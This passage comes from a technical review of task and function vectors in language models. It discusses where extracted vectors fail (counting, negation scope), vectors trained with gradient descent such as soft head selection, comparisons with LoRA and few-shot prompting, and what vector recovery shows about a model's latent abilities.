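Failures on counting tasks are harder to explain, because the answer is a single word. For example, the correct count of colours in "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". In both Qwen3 and Gemma 3, task vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy on counting. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate results spread over several tokens or layers, or that overwriting the state destroys results from earlier layers. Function vectors leave the existing state in place, but they also did poorly on counting in Qwen3, so overwriting isn't the whole explanation.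 None of these experiments test multi-step reasoning, which is far more complex than these tasks.

### Negated sentences

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested whether vectors can carry a task that depends on sentence structure. They took sentences containing "not", "no" or "n't" from a corpus of reviews. One task was to find the negation word, and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. For the scope task, they marked the negation word in the input and tried several answer formats. Given "I do not call customer service often", the model might have to copy out the scope, put brackets around it or give only its last word, "often".

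The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations, along with simple baselines that Yanaka and Yamamoto included to check for shortcuts.

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 64.5% | 65.1% | – |
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope, copied out | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope, in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Scope, last word only | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
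| Scope, 0 or 1 for each token | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

They then injected function vectors and task vectors, testing only on sentences that the model had got right with demonstrations. They left out the last format because neither model could do it. The vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 at finding the negation word. Accuracy on scope ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, format and method, and task vectors generally did better than function vectors.

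The high scores for finding the negation word are less impressive than they look because the task has only three possible answers. A vector could score well just by making "not" more likely. The task vectors also worked best in late layers, where a state taken from one sentence may already contain that sentence's answer. With so few possible answers, that answer will often be right for another sentence too.

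Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two explanations for the failure on scope. A task with answers of several words may be hard to recognise from demonstrations, or the models may not understand scope. Answer length can't be the only problem, since the vectors also did poorly when the answer was just the last word. The models had got every test item right with demonstrations, but they could have done so without understanding scope. GPT-J's few-shot accuracy on copying out the scope is about the same as the baseline's, so the model may have relied on a shortcut, such as copying everything from the negation word onwards. The vector's failure would then be weak evidence about whether one vector can represent scope.

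### Distinguishing a bad extraction from a real limit

One success is enough to show that a fixed vector can carry a task. A failure can't prove the opposite, because a better vector might exist, but some checks make a bad extraction less likely:

1. Make sure that the model does the task well with demonstrations and that the method works on easier tasks in the same model. Function vectors had no useful effect in Gemma 3 on any task, so a failure there isn't evidence about a particular task.
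2. Choose the layer, strength and number of heads on separate examples, and try both adding and overwriting. On past tenses in GPT-J, for example, a task vector did far better than a function vector.
3. Try a vector from another source, such as one composed from simpler tasks. This raised GPT-J's accuracy on the capital of the last country from 15% to 60%.
4. Read the wrong answers. If the model often gives the right word for the opposite direction, the vector probably blends two rules.
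5. Inject separate vectors at later positions in the answer. If this works, the problem is that a single injection doesn't cover the whole answer.
6. Compare the fixed vector with one that depends on the query, at the same layer. Avoid the final layer, where a fixed vector like the one Kwon and colleagues tested has no later layers to combine it with the query.

The evidence for a real limit on what one vector can do is strongest for counting, which fails in two model families, whether the vector is added to the hidden state or overwrites it. The evidence is weaker for two-way mappings, because Dong and colleagues tested only extracted task vectors.

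A single vector may also fail, for theoretical reasons, on tasks that a model has to learn from the prompt. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) analyses transformers trained on $K$ tasks, whose task vectors span at most $K - 1$ dimensions. A new family of tasks can require more distinct predictions than this space can represent, unless tiny changes in the state produce large changes in the output. The paper's theorem implies that the model's states must leave the space to represent such tasks, and in experiments they left it almost at a right angle. No mixture of vectors for the training tasks would then be enough, although a vector pointing outside the space might work. Extraction may not find that vector, so searching for it directly by gradient descent is a stronger test.

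## Vectors that are trained instead of extracted

An extracted vector is whatever the demonstrations happen to leave in the model's activations. Gradient descent can search for a better one. Researchers keep the model's weights fixed, run the model on labelled queries without demonstrations, and adjust a small set of numbers $\phi$ to make the correct answers more probable:

$$\min_{\phi}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \phi)$$

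Here $x_i$ is a query and $y_i$ its correct answer. In some methods, $\phi$ is the vector itself. In others, the vectors still come from demonstrations, and $\phi$ sets which attention heads receive them or how strongly they are applied, like the 128 strengths in Implicit In-Context Learning. These methods often match or exceed few-shot accuracy, but training usually takes hundreds of labelled examples, while the few-shot prompt holds about ten.

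### Optimising the vector directly

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* describes training a vector of 4,096 numbers and adding it to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers inject at several tokens or layers, they train a separate vector for each place. They used seven tasks: capital cities, capital letters, antonyms, film reviews, question types and two datasets about whether one statement follows from another. With eight demonstrations, the model averages slightly under 80% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy with each kind of vector.

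| Place of injection | Task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, middle layer | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, middle layer | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, middle layer | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token, middle layer, demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

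The trained vector beat the extracted vectors at every layer, including layers that suit extracted vectors better than the middle one. So a fixed vector can work at least as well as eight demonstrations on average over these tasks, but extraction didn't find one that does.

Training more vectors doesn't always help. Accuracy fell to 51.4% with vectors at five tokens and every fourth layer, mostly because of the three single-word tasks. The researchers suspect overfitting, since those tasks are simple.

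A trained vector may mostly supply the permitted answers. Two of the datasets ask whether one statement follows from another, and both use the labels "true" and "false". When the researchers applied the vector trained on one to the other, accuracy was 46%, about what guessing would give. On the five tasks with different labels, the same vector's accuracy was between 0% and 1.3%.

### Soft head selection

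Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, leave the extracted activations as they are and train only where to inject them. For each task they do the following:

1. Write 50 prompts with ten demonstrations each, and average the output of every attention head at the last token. Call the average for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$.
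2. Give every head a weight $\alpha_{\ell j}$ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5.
3. Run the model on a labelled query without demonstrations, moving each head's output at the last token towards its average:
$$a_{\ell j} \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_{\ell j})\, a_{\ell j} + \alpha_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$
4. Adjust the weights to make the correct answer more probable. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 400 steps, and keep the weights that do best on separate labelled examples.
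5. On a new query, apply the same change once, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model generate its answer as usual.

A head with $\alpha = 0$ works normally, and a head with $\alpha = 1$ outputs its demonstration average whatever the query is. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so training sets 1,024 values of $\alpha$.

Training uses one labelled query per step, and choosing the best weights uses up to 100 more. A task with enough data can therefore use about 500 labelled queries, in addition to the demonstrations used to compute the averages. Park and colleagues say that 30 to 50 labelled examples are generally enough, but this observation comes from outside their main experiments.

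The tests covered 101 tasks, including 57 short ones from the collection of Todd and colleagues. The others come from ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) and Big-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles). The table gives average accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B with prompts containing only the input and the "Q:" and "A:" markers. For comparison, fine-tuning with LoRA trains 3.4 million numbers.

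| Method | 57 short tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 9.9% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| Function vector | 33.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 17.8% |
| Task vector | 59.1% | 33.2% | 31.6% | 42.0% |
| Ten demonstrations | 76.8% | 44.0% | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Soft head selection | 90.0% | 47.3% | 38.8% | 58.0% |
| LoRA | 86.8% | 45.8% | 41.0% | 60.4% |

On the short tasks, the recovery fraction $R$ is 35% for the function vector, 74% for the task vector and 120% for soft head selection. Park and colleagues tested 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Across all of them, soft head selection scored 10 to 14 points higher on these tasks than prompting with ten demonstrations.

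$R$ can be misleading when zero-shot accuracy is zero, as it is on ANLI. The task vector closes 75% of the gap there, but its 33.2% accuracy is no better than guessing among the three possible labels. Soft head selection is 14 points more accurate than guessing.

The gain over ten demonstrations is very uneven. About 70% of it on the short tasks comes from just ten of them, all with few-shot accuracy below 50%. On the other 47, soft head selection beats demonstrations by about five points on average, and on some it does worse. Here are a few results for Llama 3.1 8B:

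| Task | No vector | Ten demonstrations | Soft head selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter after the first letter (microphone → N) | 0.6% | 5.5% | 99.2% |
| Last letter, capitalised (clean → N) | 1.2% | 20.9% | 94.0% |
| Middle of five words | 4.3% | 33.5% | 91.4% |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 16.7% | 21.1% | 89.7% |
| Alphabetically first of three words | 21.9% | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| English to French | 0.5% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
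| English to German | 1.2% | 76.1% | 68.6% |
| Country to capital | 4.8% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Multiple-choice common sense | 40.3% | 72.4% | 63.5% |

A jump from 5.5% to 99.2% could come from a skill that ten demonstrations don't bring out or from something learned from the labels. The results on the two alphabetical tasks are puzzling because accuracy is higher for finding the first of five words than for finding the first of three, which should be easier. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B show the same pattern. Gradient descent may have missed good weights on the three-word task, or the five-word lists may contain a shortcut.

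Soft head selection succeeds more clearly on French, where it nearly matches demonstrations, although function vectors often do badly when translating out of English. It also works in Gemma 3, where Li and colleagues found function vectors useless. In the 4B base model, it averages about 82% on the short tasks, compared with 69% for ten demonstrations. The heads' average outputs in that model therefore carry usable information about the tasks, so the function vector must have failed because of how its method selects heads or injects their outputs.

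### What the training supplies

After training, most heads in Llama 3.1 8B have a weight close to 0 or 1, split about evenly between the two. When Park and colleagues fully replaced the outputs of the heads with weights above 0.5, accuracy on the short tasks was 88.9%. Replacing the outputs of the other heads instead gave 3.7%, lower than with no vector. The replacement outputs for both groups were averages from the same kind of demonstrations, so the choice of heads strongly affects accuracy.

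The choice of heads seems to carry some of the task information. Park and colleagues compared the task of picking the only adjective from a list with four verbs to the task of picking the only verb from a list with four adjectives. They kept the queries and head averages from the adjective task and changed only the set of heads. Accuracy was 94.3% with the heads chosen for the adjective task but 4.8% with those chosen for the verb task, well below the 20% expected from a random pick. Similar tasks can share heads, though. The heads chosen for German work almost as well for translating into French as the ones chosen for French (80.7% and 81.2% accuracy).

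The head averages need much less data than the weights. Computing them from one ten-demonstration prompt instead of 50 lowered accuracy on the short tasks only from 90.0% to 89.7%. This fits the earlier finding for Implicit In-Context Learning, where random labels did little harm when used for extraction but a lot when used for fitting the strengths.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, also train one weight per head but use the heads differently. They compute a separate vector for each layer,

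$$v_{\ell} = \sum_{j} \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

and add it to that layer's state. The weights $\omega_{\ell j}$ can be any real number, so a head's contribution can be amplified or reversed. For text tasks in GPT-J, they train the 448 weights on prompts with shuffled demonstrations, the same kind that Todd and colleagues used to rank heads.

Saglam and colleagues report good results on text and on regression, where they found that earlier vectors failed. In the regression experiments, a small transformer predicts the values of a new function in each prompt. They train one set of weights across many functions, and each function supplies its own head averages. Training on the labels therefore produces a general way to read demonstrations, while the details of a particular function still come from its demonstrations. In the text experiments, the labels come from the vector's own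 task, so they can supply more of the task directly.

Training can also produce a different vector for every query, as in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Like the linear task vector of Kwon and colleagues, such a method can do well without showing that any fixed vector encodes the task. Some of the computation for the task may happen while the vector is being generated.

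### Two vectors for questions about images

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) trains a pair of vectors and adds them to the input before the first layer. The readout vector is added to the last token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The context vector is added to nearly everything else, including the question and the image. In an 8B model, the two vectors have 8,192 numbers in total.

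The method uses two vectors because an image takes up many tokens. In one test with Idefics2, 76% of the training signal fell on the last token and the answer words, but a single vector spread over all tokens would have put less than 2% of its change there. The method also divides each vector by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens it covers, so that a large image doesn't make the total change larger.

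Ding and colleagues trained the two vectors on 1,000 labelled questions. On VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs, Idefics2 scored 47.6% with no demonstrations, 67.6% with 16 demonstrations and 73.4% with the vectors. On OK-VQA, where the questions need outside knowledge, it scored 29.5% with no demonstrations, 57.4% with eight and 61.0% with the vectors. LoRA reached 71.1% on VQAv2 and 59.2% on OK-VQA with the same training data, so other methods that use the labels can also achieve much of the improvement over demonstrations.

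To see what each vector does, Ding and colleagues added them separately to 1,000 new prompts from each dataset and looked at the first token of the answer. With only the context vector, the right answer ranked first among the task's possible answers 10 percentage points more often than with no vector on VQAv2, and 14 points more often on OK-VQA. But the model generated the right answer for only 0.3% of VQAv2 prompts and 10.5% of OK-VQA prompts, because the most probable next token was usually not an answer. The readout vector makes the model produce an answer, and using both vectors together gave the best results on both measures.

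The context vector alone would therefore produce a clear gain on a test that compares only the permitted answers, like the classification tests of Kwon and colleagues, but almost none on a test of what the model writes.

The context vector seems to improve the model's use of the image. With the readout vector alone, Idefics2 answered "yes" to 45% of the VQAv2 questions whose correct answer was "no". Adding the context vector lowered this to 26%. Accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" stayed near 80%, whereas a general preference for "no" would have lowered it. When Ding and colleagues swapped in the wrong image, the probability of the right answer also fell further with the context vector than without it.

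The two vectors have separate roles partly because they were trained together. When Ding and colleagues trained each one by itself, Idefics2 scored 72.8% on VQAv2 with the context vector and 71.8% with the readout vector, compared with 73.5% for the pair. A single vector can therefore be trained both to make the model answer and to improve its choice, with only a small loss in accuracy. The near-zero output from the context vector alone doesn't show a limit on what one vector can do, because that vector had been trained alongside a readout vector.

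### Comparing methods on the same labels

If a vector trained on hundreds of labelled examples beats a prompt with ten demonstrations, the labels were useful, but the vector may not be an especially good way to use them. A better test compares the vector with fine-tuning on the same examples, or with a prompt that contains as many of them as possible.

Soft head selection in Llama 3.1 8B averages 58.5% over four groups of tasks, compared with 51.1% for ten demonstrations. LoRA also averages 58.5%, but it trains about 3,300 times as many parameters. Soft head selection does better than LoRA on the short tasks and ANLI, and worse on the exam questions and reasoning puzzles.

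Ding and colleagues compared several methods on the 18 word tasks from Hendel and colleagues. Every method used the same data, with at most 256 training examples per task and 64 more for choosing settings. The table gives averages over five models, including GPT-J and LLaMA 7B, with $R$ measured against 15 demonstrations.

| Method | Accuracy | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 12.5% | 0% |
| Function vector | 48.2% | 46% |
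| Task vector | 75.8% | 81% |
| LoRA | 77.7% | 83% |
| Five demonstrations | 86.8% | 95% |
| 15 demonstrations | 90.8% | 100% |
| Soft head selection | 91.0% | 100% |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5% | 101% |

Training closes the rest of the gap that extracted vectors leave, but 15 demonstrations do almost as well as up to 256 training examples.

LoRA scores below five demonstrations here, although it beat ten by a wide margin on similar tasks in the study by Park and colleagues. The settings may explain the low score. Ding and colleagues chose between two learning rates for LoRA but varied their own method's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.5, along with several other settings. A fair comparison would put equal effort into tuning both methods, in addition to giving them the same labels.

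Longer prompts are a stronger baseline on only some tasks. Park and colleagues tested prompts with up to 100 demonstrations on four tasks. With 100, ordinary prompting matched soft head selection at classifying news and at finding the name of an organisation in a sentence. Extra demonstrations helped little at picking the middle word of five or the alphabetically last of five, so training's advantage on those two tasks doesn't come only from seeing more examples. With images, more demonstrations can lower accuracy. Idefics2 fell from 67.6% on VQAv2 with 16 demonstrations to 53.8% with 32.

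Neither study puts its full training set in the prompt. For single-word tasks, 256 examples would take a few thousand tokens, which is too many for GPT-J's context window but easily fits in Llama 3.1's. Comparing the accuracy of prompting, fine-tuning and trained vectors at 10, 50 and 250 labels would show which method uses the labels best.

Even if a trained vector only matches few-shot accuracy, it can save time by keeping the prompt short. On one graphics card, Park and colleagues needed 172 minutes to classify 10,000 news items with soft head selection, including the training, and 248 minutes with ten demonstrations in every prompt. At those speeds, the time saved makes up for the training time after roughly 650 queries.

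## What recovery shows about abilities the model already had

When a function vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms without demonstrations, it is tempting to conclude that GPT-J could already produce antonyms. The argument has three premises:

1. The vector is the same for every query.
2. The vector doesn't contain the answers to the test queries.
3. With the vector and no demonstrations, the model answers many of the test queries correctly.

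The link between a particular query and its answer must then be in the weights. If so, the model has latent task competence, an ability in the weights that a given prompt doesn't bring out.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the vector could store a rule, which can also be the same for every query and contain no answers. Suppose the task is regression, $y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, and the vector stores $\mathbf{w}$. All three premises hold, but the vector supplies the rule and the model's weights supply only multiplication and addition. Recovery therefore shows that the model's weights hold some procedure that gives the right answers when combined with the vector. To show that the model already had the rule, the argument needs a fourth premise, that the vector didn't supply it.

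### Testing the premises

Task vectors and function vectors are the same for every query by construction. The linear task vector of Kwon and colleagues varies with the query, so the argument that the model already had the ability doesn't apply to it. Correct answers support the argument only if they pass the majority-label control.

For some tasks, the vector itself contains answers. When Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's final matrix to the capital-city vector, the top five words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The plural vector gave plural nouns such as "cards" and "helmets". The antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", instead of a list of answers.

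The argument still holds if the vector contains a set of possible answers, as long as it doesn't specify which answer goes with which query. The capital-city vector is the same for France and Thailand, so something else must make the model produce Paris for one and Bangkok for the other.

An extracted vector is unlikely to contain a table of input-output pairs, such as countries and their capitals. Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on words that were not in the extraction prompts, and the model's later layers would need some way to look up an entry. A vector would have room for such a table, though. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so the capitals of 200 countries would need only about 3,000 bits.

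This defence is weaker for vectors trained on labelled examples, because training can put information from the labels into the vector. It is also weaker for tasks with very few possible answers, such as finding the negation word.

### Evidence that the vector triggers a computation

The antonym proof shows that a vector can't carry the rule in the simplest way, as a fixed step from each word to its opposite. The same proof applies to any other mapping that returns to its starting point when repeated, such as from each day of the week to the next. A vector could still carry such a rule in another way, because the layers above the injection point are nonlinear and can respond to the same vector differently for each query.

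A vector might also work just by making likely answers more probable. To test this, Todd and colleagues built a replacement for each vector that matched its decoded probabilities over either its top 100 words or the whole vocabulary. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on queries without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
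| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four of the six tasks, the 100-word version scores less than 6%, so boosting the most likely words isn't enough. Capital cities are the exception, but even there, a list of 100 words doesn't match capitals to countries, so GPT-J must supply the pairing.

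The last column is harder to interpret. A vector rebuilt to match the scores of 50,000 words can differ from the original in only a few ways, so its success doesn't show that word probabilities carry the task. Its failures aren't conclusive either, because the model rescales a state before decoding it. Vectors of different lengths can therefore decode to the same words, and a rebuilt vector may fail because it is too short or too long. The two rebuilt capital-city scores also vary by 15 to 19 points between runs.

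Todd and colleagues found that accuracy drops when they add function vectors near the top of the model. This is further evidence that the vectors don't work only by directly boosting the right words, since a vector that did so should work well there. The drop is sharpest in the largest models, even though function vectors added at earlier layers are most effective in those models. However, the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length has less influence later on. Scaling the vector to the size of the stream at each layer would test how much this matters.

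Ordinary text provides better evidence that the model already had the procedure. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) broke down task vectors from Gemma 1 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The researchers adjusted the features' weights to keep the vector effective while using as few features as possible, which removed about 70% of the active ones.

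Some of the remaining features are also active in text without demonstrations. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, an antonym feature is active on "and", just before the antonym. Adding single features to zero-shot prompts usually helped with only one task or a group of related ones, such as translation. The antonym vector therefore seems to recreate part of a state that Gemma enters by itself when an opposite is likely to come next.

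Kharlapenko and colleagues used task examples to choose the features, so some could have been selected for other reasons. But they didn't use the ordinary text to choose them, so the match between the task examples and the ordinary text is informative. This kind of evidence is available only for tasks that people perform in ordinary writing, which excludes an invented code.

### Answers that can't be read from the activations

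*Steerable but Not Decodable* compares accuracy with a vector to what can be read from the model's activations without one. Nadaf read the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the state at each layer, and checked whether the answer's first token was among the ten most probable. Nadaf counted both the vector and the lens as successful above 10% accuracy.

The vector and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and both failed in one. Only the lens succeeded in three, and only the vector succeeded in ten. In the Llama base model, for example, a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy on capital cities with one template, whereas the lens reached at most 5.6% at any layer.

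The answer might have been present in a form that the final matrix can't decode. Nadaf therefore trained a small neural network to predict answers from the activations and tested it on new inputs. The network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on shuffled answers. For the colours of objects, the control had the right colour in its top ten 88–99% of the time, at least as often as the real network, because there are few common colours. Without the control, the real network's results on colours would have looked like successful decoding.

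When the answer is really absent without the vector, the layers above the injection must compute it after the vector is added, so the vector isn't just revealing a finished result. This supports Nadaf's view that the vectors work as instructions instead of answers.

However, the most striking cases may partly reflect the scoring. When Nadaf used the lens on runs with the vector, the right token for capital cities in the Llama base model was in the top ten at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's next-token prediction. If the test included that layer, as the test without the vector did, 88% of the answers can't have come first. They may have appeared later in the five-token continuation, or the test may have checked for the wrong form of the token, such as one without a leading space. In either case, a low lens score doesn't show that the computation was hidden.

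The Mistral results don't have this problem. In the instruction-tuned model, adding the vector raised the lens's score for object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. The vectors themselves decode mostly to unrelated words. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of their top 50 words were correct outputs for the task, depending on the model. So in Mistral, the answer becomes readable only after later layers have processed the vector.

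### Recognising an old task or learning a new one

Demonstrations can help a model in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues named in 2023. In task recognition, the model uses them to identify a task it can already do, while in task learning it uses them to acquire an input-output rule it didn't have. Min and colleagues had already found that random labels in demonstrations often do little harm in classification, which suggests that much of the benefit there doesn't come from learning the rule.

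A vector only needs to identify the task if it works by task recognition, but it has to carry the new rule if it works by task learning. Tests on antonyms and capital cities can't distinguish the two explanations well, because the training text surely contains many of the correct pairs.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small transformers on tasks they could control completely. In one experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of a biased die. A model can recognise the die as one from its training, or it can estimate the probabilities by counting the rolls. When a model recognises training tasks, its state after $t$ rolls is approximately

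$$\mathbf{h}_t \approx \boldsymbol{\mu}_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_k + \boldsymbol{\nu}_{s_t}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ is the average state at that position, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_k$ is the task vector of die $k$, and $\boldsymbol{\nu}_{s_t}$ depends on the latest roll $s_t$. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to one, and each roughly matches the probability that the die is number $k$ given the rolls so far. As the rolls accumulate, the weight shifts to a single task vector.

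For new tasks, the models use different directions, almost perpendicular to the task vectors. Yan and colleagues tested this on dice, regression and sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one, by removing each set of directions in turn and measuring how much of the benefit of context was lost. Removing the task-vector directions eliminated at least 84% of the benefit on the common training tasks but at most 13% on new tasks. Removing the other directions eliminated 85% to nearly 100% of it on new tasks and at most 4% on common ones. Recognition and learning can therefore use separate parts of the state in the same model.

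The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues took 12 word tasks from the collection of Todd and colleagues and made unnatural variants by changing the input word or the answer. With more demonstrations, the states for ordinary tasks moved towards their task vectors, while the states for the variants stayed nearly perpendicular to those vectors. This held in all 12 models except Gemma 3 4B. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any small set of task vectors. A vector extracted from one of the variants might still make the model perform that variant.

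An invented rule can also have familiar parts. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, with demonstrations such as "4+3=8" and "3+2=6". Each prompt contains 32 such sums, arranged so that the model can't succeed by copying an earlier answer. Hardly any training text would contain this rule, but most models can add and name the next number. A vector that made a model do off-by-one addition could be triggering those two abilities in order. That would be a new combination of old abilities, but it wouldn't show whether a vector can carry a rule with no familiar parts.

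Regression is a stricter test because no model can know a randomly drawn $\mathbf{w}$ in advance. Kwon and colleagues prompted LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30 text demonstrations of $y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, with six numbers in each input $\mathbf{x}$. They drew every weight and input number from a standard normal distribution, so always answering 0 would give a mean squared error of about 6 over many tasks.

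| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always answering 0 (expected) | 6.00 |
| Task vector | 5.97 |
| State vector | 5.35 |
| Function vector | 5.23 |
| Linear task vector | 5.13 |
| 30 demonstrations | 3.97 |

The task vector did about as well as always answering 0. The function vector closed 38% of the gap between that baseline and demonstrations. This percentage is very rough because the true baseline depends on which weights Kwon and colleagues drew. They also tested a nonlinear regression task, for which always answering 0 would give an error of about 3. Demonstrations gave an error of 3.33, so there was no clear learning for a vector to recover.

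A vector recovered much more of the rule in the small regression networks of Yang, Lin and colleagues. These networks were trained only on such problems, so their later layers could presumably use a vector that described a new $\mathbf{w}$. Little in LLaMA's training would have taught it to do this. Whether a vector can convey a new rule may therefore depend on whether the model already has a general procedure for applying rules of that form.

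### Zero-shot accuracy as a predictor

Nadaf also finds that, across the 12 tasks, a model's zero-shot accuracy when the prompt names the task correlates with its accuracy when given the vector. The correlation ranges from 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than add new ones.

The conclusion may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Accuracy with the vector is zero-shot accuracy $Z$ plus the gain $G$, so a correlation with $Z$ is partly built in. If $Z$ and $G$ were completely unrelated, the correlation would be

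$$r = \frac{\sigma_Z}{\sqrt{\sigma_Z^2 + \sigma_G^2}}$$

where $\sigma_Z$ and $\sigma_G$ are their standard deviations across tasks. With the values for the Llama base model, this gives 0.78, not far below the actual 0.87. The correlation between zero-shot accuracy and the gain itself is only 0.36 in that model, and it falls as low as −0.25 in Mistral Instruct. These low values aren't decisive either, because a task with high zero-shot accuracy has less room to improve.

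In the Llama base model, few-shot accuracy predicts the vector's success at least as well, with a correlation of 0.92. But few-shot accuracy can partly reflect what the model learned from the prompt. Some tasks may also be easier under any method, or suit the scoring better, which would make all three accuracies rise and fall together.

A model can have an ability and still score low on it zero-shot. Mistral Instruct gets 2% on antonyms when the prompt asks for them and 78% with a vector. But all 12 tasks are familiar to the model, so the correlation can't show what happens with a rule it didn't learn in training. A better test would include invented codes that pair items at random, and check whether vectors fail on them even when the model can apply the codes with demonstrations.

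### A mapping from a 72B model to a 7B model

One experiment by Kwon and colleagues seems to show a small model gaining an ability from a larger one. They adapted their linear task vector to transfer the effect of demonstrations from Qwen 2.5 72B to Qwen 2.5 7B, which share a vocabulary:

1. Run the 72B model on 256 unlabelled queries with ten demonstrations in the prompt, and record its score for each token in the vocabulary.
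2. Run the 7B model on each query alone, and record its final state and its own scores.
3. Fit a matrix that predicts the difference between the two sets of scores from the 7B model's state.
4. On a new query, run only the 7B model and add the predicted difference to its scores.

The table shows accuracy on four of the eight datasets and the average across all eight. "Own mapping" means that Kwon and colleagues fitted the linear task vector to the 7B model's own few-shot runs.

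| Dataset | 7B, zero-shot | 7B, own mapping | 7B, ten demonstrations | 7B, mapping from 72B | 72B, ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 56.80 | 66.52 | 76.00 | 90.24 | 95.80 |
| DBPedia | 73.20 | 77.24 | 83.48 | 92.68 | 95.64 |
| SST-5 | 20.00 | 33.16 | 46.60 | 42.48 | 46.12 |
| TREC | 67.20 | 84.32 | 87.04 | 71.16 | 75.44 |
| All eight | 58.78 | 73.57 | 80.61 | 80.00 | 84.28 |

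(DBPedia has 14 labels, so its prompts contain 14 demonstrations.)

On Subj, which involves labeling sentences as objective or subjective, the mapping raises the 7B model's accuracy to 14 points above its own few-shot accuracy. The mapping may have imported information from the 72B model. During fitting, the larger model's scores act as detailed labels for 256 queries, and on Subj its top choice is right about 96% of the time.

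The results on other datasets support this reading. The 72B model's mapping helps most where that model's few-shot accuracy is much higher than the 7B model's. On TREC, where the 72B model is less accurate, using its mapping instead of the 7B model's own lowers accuracy by 13 points. Across the eight datasets, the change in accuracy from switching to the 72B mapping correlates at 0.95 with the difference between the models' few-shot accuracies.

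The other reading is that the 7B model's state already contained the information, but the model wasn't using it. No layers follow the mapping, so it can't set off any further processing. On Subj, the choice depends only on the sign of

$$(\mathbf{e}_{\text{subj}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{obj}} + \mathbf{m}_{\text{subj}} - \mathbf{m}_{\text{obj}})^{\top}\,\mathbf{h}(x)$$

where $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the 7B model's zero-shot state, $\mathbf{e}$ stands for the rows of its final matrix, and $\mathbf{m}$ for the rows of the fitted one. This is a linear classifier with a single direction. It gets 90% of new sentences right, so the 7B model's zero-shot states must already have separated most objective sentences from subjective ones along some direction.

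The two readings are compatible. The 7B model's layers produced states that separate the classes, and the 72B model's scores identified which direction to use and which label each side should get. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the 7B model gained the ability to distinguish the sentences, or that it could have found the right direction from its own ten demonstrations.

Most of the imported mapping's apparent advantage over few-shot prompting seems to disappear when the prompt contains more examples. In the main experiment of Kwon and colleagues, the 7B model reached 89.68% on Subj with 30 demonstrations, almost the same as with the imported mapping, and 97.32% on DBPedia with 28. The comparison isn't perfect, since zero-shot accuracy on Subj is 56.8% in one experiment and 48.8% in the other.

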